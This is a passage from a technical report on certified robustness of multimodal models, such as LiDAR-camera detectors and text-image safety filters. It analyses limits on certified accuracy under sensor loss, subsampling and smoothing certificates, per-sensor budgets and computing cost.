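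Fusion helped, but how much depended heavily on the design. CLOCs, which combines SECOND with a camera detector, was the only model with certified boxes over the full range. FocalsConv had a certified detection in every rotated scene but in none of the shifted ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that it relies heavily on image features. The zeros for SECOND partly reflect the confidence threshold. For rotations of up to 20°, its boxes were certified in all scenes, but its confidence could fall below 0.8 in every one.

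None of these certificates covers the removal of a sensor, since no rotation or shift of a vehicle produces a black image or an empty point cloud. The added noise doesn't cover it either, because blanking an image is too large a change. COMMIT's images have 64 × 87 pixels, so if the colour values range from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, blanking one is a change of at least 65 on the scale used for the image radius above. With noise of σ = 0.25, a unanimous vote of 1,000 noisy copies certifies changes of up to about 0.7.

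A certifier could repeat the whole procedure with an empty point cloud and require both runs to succeed, which would double the computation. The second run would probably certify very few scenes unless the developers had trained the detector with modality dropout.

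## What a larger radius costs in clean accuracy

Certifying a model against larger attacks usually lowers its accuracy. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because a model cannot use data that an attacker has removed. The rest comes from the certification method, and another method may avoid it.

### The upper limit on certified accuracy

Certified accuracy against the loss of a sensor can't exceed the accuracy of the best possible model that uses only the remaining sensors. To prove this, take any fused model f and suppose the attacker can cut the LiDAR:

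1. Define a camera-only model g(C) = f(C, ∅_L), which runs f with an empty point cloud every time.
2. If f classifies a scene correctly and has a certificate for it, f must give the same correct class without the LiDAR. So g is also correct on that scene.
3. The certified accuracy of f is therefore at most the accuracy of g, which is at most that of the best camera-only model.

If the attacker can choose between several sets of sensors, the argument applies to each set, and the lowest resulting accuracy is the limit. A larger radius adds sets, so it cannot raise the limit.

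The limit holds for every certification method. It also holds for a model that reconstructs the missing LiDAR scan from the camera image, because the reconstruction adds no information to the image. Data from before the attack can raise the limit, so a car that still has an earlier LiDAR scan can do better than one with only the current camera image.

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) prove a related limit for attacks that change an input slightly. The limit is based on the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. A robust model has to give the same class to everything near an input, which makes the classes overlap more and raises the Bayes error. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they calculate an upper limit of 67.49% on certified accuracy, while the best method had reached 62.84% by 2023. The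 limit falls as the permitted change grows.

Both limits arise because an attack can make inputs from different classes identical. For example, two street scenes with the same camera image but different LiDAR point clouds become the same input once the attack removes the LiDAR stream.

A weaker guarantee, which may fail for a small share of the possible changes, has a higher limit on accuracy. According to *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), the error under such a guarantee is still at least the Bayes error for full robustness within a much smaller neighbourhood. But an attacker who can choose any change will look for those the guarantee doesn't cover.

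### A label that needs both sensors

The unavoidable loss can be very large when neither sensor is informative alone. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each report 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The correct label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one sensor reports 1 and 0 otherwise.

In some two-label tasks, the camera and LiDAR readings together determine the label, but either reading alone leaves both labels equally likely. A model that uses both sensors can always be right, but a model that uses only one is right at most half of the time. Clean accuracy can therefore be 100%, but certified accuracy against the loss of one sensor is at most 50%.

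A model can reach both figures at once by computing the exclusive-or when the data is complete and predicting 0 whenever a sensor is missing. It then has a certificate for every input with label 0 and for none with label 1. If label 1 means "pedestrian", the model has no certificate for any pedestrian, so certified accuracy should be reported separately for each class.

Giving each sensor one vote would also lower clean accuracy, because even with the best possible submodels, a vote gets at most three of the four combinations right. *BioSync* (2026) includes a continuous version of this problem, a simulated task for wearable sensors. The class is the sign of the product of two hidden signals, one related to heart-rate variability and the other to brain activity.

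*Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a more general approach that divides the information about a label into three parts. Redundant information is available from either sensor alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two combined. In the exclusive-or example, all the information is synergistic. Losing the LiDAR removes its unique information and all the synergistic information. If the attacker can cut either sensor, only the redundant information is safe.

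Purely synergistic cases seem to be uncommon. Delattre and colleagues searched 1,680 examples from MM-SafetyBench, a test of multimodal safety, for text-image pairs that their classifier labels as unsafe only when it is given both the text and the image. Of these examples, 7.5% met this condition. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) reports little synergy in models that process sound and video, even on questions designed to require both.

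That second result describes the information the models use, which may differ from the information in the questions. It is also unfavorable for certification, because the models relied mostly on information unique to one modality, which is lost when that modality is removed.

### Sensors that make different mistakes

In most tasks, a model is fairly accurate with any one sensor alone. Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 scenes correctly with both sensors, 85 with the camera alone and 80 with the LiDAR alone. A scene counts towards certified accuracy against the loss of either sensor only if all three predictions are correct.

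Certified accuracy is between 60% and 80%. It is 80% if the errors overlap completely, because the 80 scenes that the LiDAR gets right are then also correct in the other two cases. It is 60% if no two errors fall on the same scene, because the 5 + 15 + 20 = 40 errors then affect 40 different scenes.

The range depends on which sensors the attacker can reach:

| Exposed sensors | Certified accuracy |
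|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| LiDAR only | 80–85% |
| Camera only | 75–80% |
| Either one, but not both at once | 60–80% |

Only running all three cases on the same scenes shows where in the range a model lies.

### When clean accuracy has to fall

None of this requires lower clean accuracy. If the system notices that a sensor is missing, it can switch to a predictor made for the remaining ones. In the example above, it keeps using the 95% predictor as long as both sensors work. However, between 15 and 35 of the 95 scenes it classifies correctly have no certificate, because at least one of the other predictors gives a different answer.

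*Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (2026) describes a model for intensive care that works in a similar way. It has separate routes for single modalities, pairs of modalities and all three together. When a modality is missing, the model switches off every route that uses it and reweights the rest, without retraining.

Clean and certified accuracy can still conflict when the data leave the label uncertain. Suppose that 60% of the scenes with the same sensor data contain a pedestrian, and that a model predicts "clear road" from either sensor alone. If it predicts "pedestrian" from the complete data, it is correct in 60% of these scenes, but the prediction cannot be certified because removing a sensor changes it. If it predicts "clear road" instead, it is correct in only 40%, but the prediction stays the same when either sensor is removed.

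A null input that resembles real data can also lower clean accuracy. If the software represents a dead camera with a black image, the model cannot distinguish an unlit tunnel from a camera failure with the same LiDAR data. If 1% of undamaged scenes have a black camera image, this ambiguity can lower clean accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Partial removal makes such confusion harder to avoid. Suppose the camera image is black and an attacker deletes a pedestrian's LiDAR points. If the remaining scan matches one from an empty road, the model can't both classify the empty road correctly and be certified to detect the pedestrian despite the deletion.

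A single network trained to handle every set of sensors loses accuracy that separate predictors keep. The clearest example is the text-image model that lost the most in tests by Sui and colleagues. On SNLI-VE, where the task is to decide whether a sentence follows from an image, its F1 score fell from 86.64 with both inputs to 66.35 without the image, while a text-only model scored 81.85. By this estimate, the missing image accounts for only 4.8 of the 20.3 lost points, and using a separate text-only model would have avoided losing the other 15.5.

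Retraining this model on complete and image-free examples recovered most of the avoidable loss, but lowered the score on complete inputs by 0.94 points. The same training lowered that score by 1.40 and 0.53 points for two other architectures. In other studies, modality dropout has lowered scores on complete inputs by amounts ranging from about half a point to more than ten points. Switching to the separate text-only model when the image was missing would have reached 81.85 on those inputs and left the score on complete inputs unchanged, but the system would have to store a second model.

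The text-only score may be unusually high, because Sui and colleagues acknowledge concerns that sentences in this dataset give away part of the answer.

### What subsampling adds

Subsampling certificates such as MMCert have a cost of their own, because the base model never sees the whole input. Suppose only one modality is exposed, and each copy keeps k of its n elements. If the attacker deletes r elements, a randomly chosen element survives with probability 1 − r/n. When k is much smaller than n, the overlap is therefore about

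ρ ≈ (1 − r/n)ᵏ.

A certificate against deletion requires a vote gap of at least 1 − ρ. Solving for r gives the largest share of the modality that the attacker may delete:

r/n ≈ 1 − (1 − gap)^(1/k).

The table shows this share for three vote gaps. With seven classes and the error level that Wang and colleagues use, 100 unanimous votes prove a gap of 0.83, and 10,000 prove one of 0.998:

| Elements kept per copy | Gap 0.50 | Gap 0.83 | Gap 0.998 |
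|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 13% | 30% | 71% |
| 20 | 3% | 8% | 27% |

For large k, doubling the number of elements kept roughly halves the certified share. Keeping more elements also makes the base model more accurate, so choosing how many to keep means balancing accuracy against the certified share.

Suppose a fraction q of the frames in a video clip clearly show the speaker's emotion. Assume the base model recognises the emotion if its copy contains at least one clear frame, and otherwise gives every class an equal score. The vote gap is then about 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, and inserting this into the formula gives r/n = q for every k. This is also the true limit, since an attacker who deletes all the clear frames leaves the model no emotion to recognise.

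In this model, a larger k would not shrink the radius if the certifier could measure the gap exactly. If 30% of the frames are clear and each copy keeps 20, the true gap is 0.999. But with 100 votes the certifier can prove a gap of only 0.83, so the certificate covers 8% of the frames rather than 30%. With 10,000 votes, it could cover up to 27%. Much of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and radius therefore comes from limiting the number of votes to save computing time.

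A very small k causes a different problem, because many copies may contain no clear frame. If only 5% of the frames are clear, single-frame copies give a gap of 0.05, which is hard to distinguish from a tie with 100 votes, while 20-frame copies give a gap of 0.64. Some clips also require several frames together, for example to show a change of expression.

### More corruption, fewer certificates

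Hybrid smoothing, the method of Delattre and colleagues against joint changes to text and images, shows a similar trade-off in practice. It replaces each token in the exposed part of the text with a random one, with probability β. A higher β gives the attacker's tokens less influence, but also produces noisier text:

| Corruption rate β | Examples with a certificate | Mean certified text budget |
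|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 2.29 tokens |
| 0.25 | 71% | 3.07 tokens |
| 0.5 | 59% | 4.00 tokens |
| 1.0 | 41% | 8.00 tokens |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1.0 more than triples the mean budget but halves the share of examples with a certificate. All four percentages are multiples of 1/17, so the sample was probably small.

In the last row, β = 1.0, so the model replaces every token that the attacker could have appended. This is equivalent to ignoring an exposed sensor completely, so the attack has practically no effect on the vote. The budget in this row is probably 8 because that was the largest budget tested.

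The loss of accuracy depends strongly on how much of the input the method corrupts. Delattre and colleagues measured the smoothed classifier's accuracy without an attack or image noise. When only the exposed end of the text was corrupted, accuracy was 94.9% at β = 0.25 and 88.8% at β = 0.5. When the whole text was corrupted, it fell to 32.4% and 3.8% at the same values of β. Image noise reduced accuracy much less than corrupting the whole text did. With σ = 1.0 and no text corruption, accuracy was about 89% to 92%.

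The classifier scored 100% without smoothing, which suggests that the test contained only unsafe examples it already recognised. The figures therefore probably don't include false alarms on harmless content. This matters because the filter's very low threshold makes false alarms more likely, and even a filter that rejected everything would have perfect accuracy on unsafe examples and unlimited robustness.

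### Labels that depend on a few details

Delattre and colleagues also tested MMCert-style subsampling on about 100 hateful memes whose text and image are each harmless alone. They used 10,000 reduced copies of each meme:

| Share of text and image kept | Average share of "unsafe" votes | Memes with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.0% | 0 of 100 |
| 20% | 5.6% | 0 of 100 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 0 of 100 |
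| 5% | 1.8% | 0 of 100 |

Keeping all of one modality and 20% of the other also produced no certificates. If a meme is hateful because of one word and one part of the image, a copy that keeps half of the text and half of the image contains both that word and that part only 25% of the time.

The comparison is not entirely fair to MMCert. If the average share of unsafe votes is 12%, some memes must have a share above the threshold of one in 22,000 that hybrid smoothing used. The comparison must therefore have used a higher threshold, presumably a majority. The classifier also appears not to have been retrained on reduced inputs, although Wang and colleagues consider such retraining necessary for good accuracy.

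But the lower threshold would hardly have helped. At a keep rate of 50%, deleting one word affects half of the copies, and in the worst case all the unsafe votes come from that half. Certifying against a single deletion therefore requires an unsafe share above 50%, whatever the threshold. At the other keep rates, the average unsafe share is also well below the minimum needed for certification.

Part of the failure is unavoidable, because deleting the one word that makes a meme hateful can make the meme harmless, and a good classifier should then change its prediction. Hybrid smoothing can certify many of these memes because it assumes the attacker deletes nothing.

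### Choosing a budget for each sensor

Each additional budget can lower certified accuracy, so the certifier should start with what an attacker can physically do to each sensor. In the example with accuracies of 95%, 85% and 80%, certified accuracy is at least 80% if the certifier can show that only the LiDAR is exposed, but at most 80% if either sensor could fail.

In MMCert, all the sensors share one allowance. The overlaps of the individual modalities multiply, so their logarithms add up, and the condition for deletion becomes

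−ln ρ₁ − ln ρ₂ ≤ −ln(1 − gap).

With a gap of 0.83, the right side is about 1.77. In the emotion test of Wang and colleagues, allowing for 10 deleted image frames uses about 0.50 of this, or 28%. The certificate can then cover only about 100 deleted audio samples, compared with 140 if no image frames are deleted.

Delattre and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in census data used to predict a person's income. When the attacker could change only numerical values, more than 30% of the predictions were correct and certified for changes of size 1.9. When the attacker could also change two categories, such as occupation, no prediction was certified for changes larger than 0.75.

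A useful baseline for any certificate is a model that ignores the exposed sensor. If the LiDAR is exposed and a camera-only model is correct on 85% of scenes, that model's certified accuracy is 85% against every attack on the LiDAR, including false data. A smoothed fusion model whose clean and certified accuracy are both below 85% is not worth using. This comparison doesn't work if the attacker can choose which sensor to attack, because there is then no single sensor to ignore.

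*Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) argues that training against the most damaging deletion prepares a model for a scenario that is very unlikely in practice, and proposes training for the average case instead.

Whether that objection holds depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Suppose one model is correct on 95% of undamaged scenes and 60% of attacked ones, while a more robust model scores 93% and 80%. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model does less harm overall only when attacks affect more than about 9% of scenes. If an error during an attack is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Errors during attacks could plausibly be more harmful, since an attacker can wait until a mistake would cause a crash.

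### Computing time

Larger certificates also take longer to compute. Delattre and colleagues timed the process on an H100 GPU, using 10,000 copies of each example. Smoothing only the image took about 156 seconds per example, and hybrid smoothing took about 500 seconds because it tests several text budgets. Nearly all of this time goes into running the classifier, and calculating the certificate itself takes less than a second.

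A faster version of hybrid smoothing cut the computing time by about 90%, to 44 seconds. It also reduced the mean certified image radius by 25%, from 2.07 to 1.55, and the mean certified text budget by 17%, from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens.

Certifying whole-stream removal with known null inputs takes far less computation than voting over many copies. At the 41 milliseconds per run measured for the Grace-BEV detector, a car with one camera and one LiDAR needs three runs, or about 0.12 seconds per scene. A vote over 100 copies takes about 4 seconds, and one over 10,000 takes almost 7 minutes. For a test set of 1,000 scenes, the three-run method takes about two minutes and the 10,000-copy vote takes nearly five days.

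The difference matters even more on the road. A system with separate predictors needs only one run per scan, whereas a smoothed model needs one run for each copy of the scan in its vote. With 100 copies and ten scans per second, the smoothed model would need 1,000 runs per second, which would take about 41 processors as fast as the one in the Grace-BEV test.
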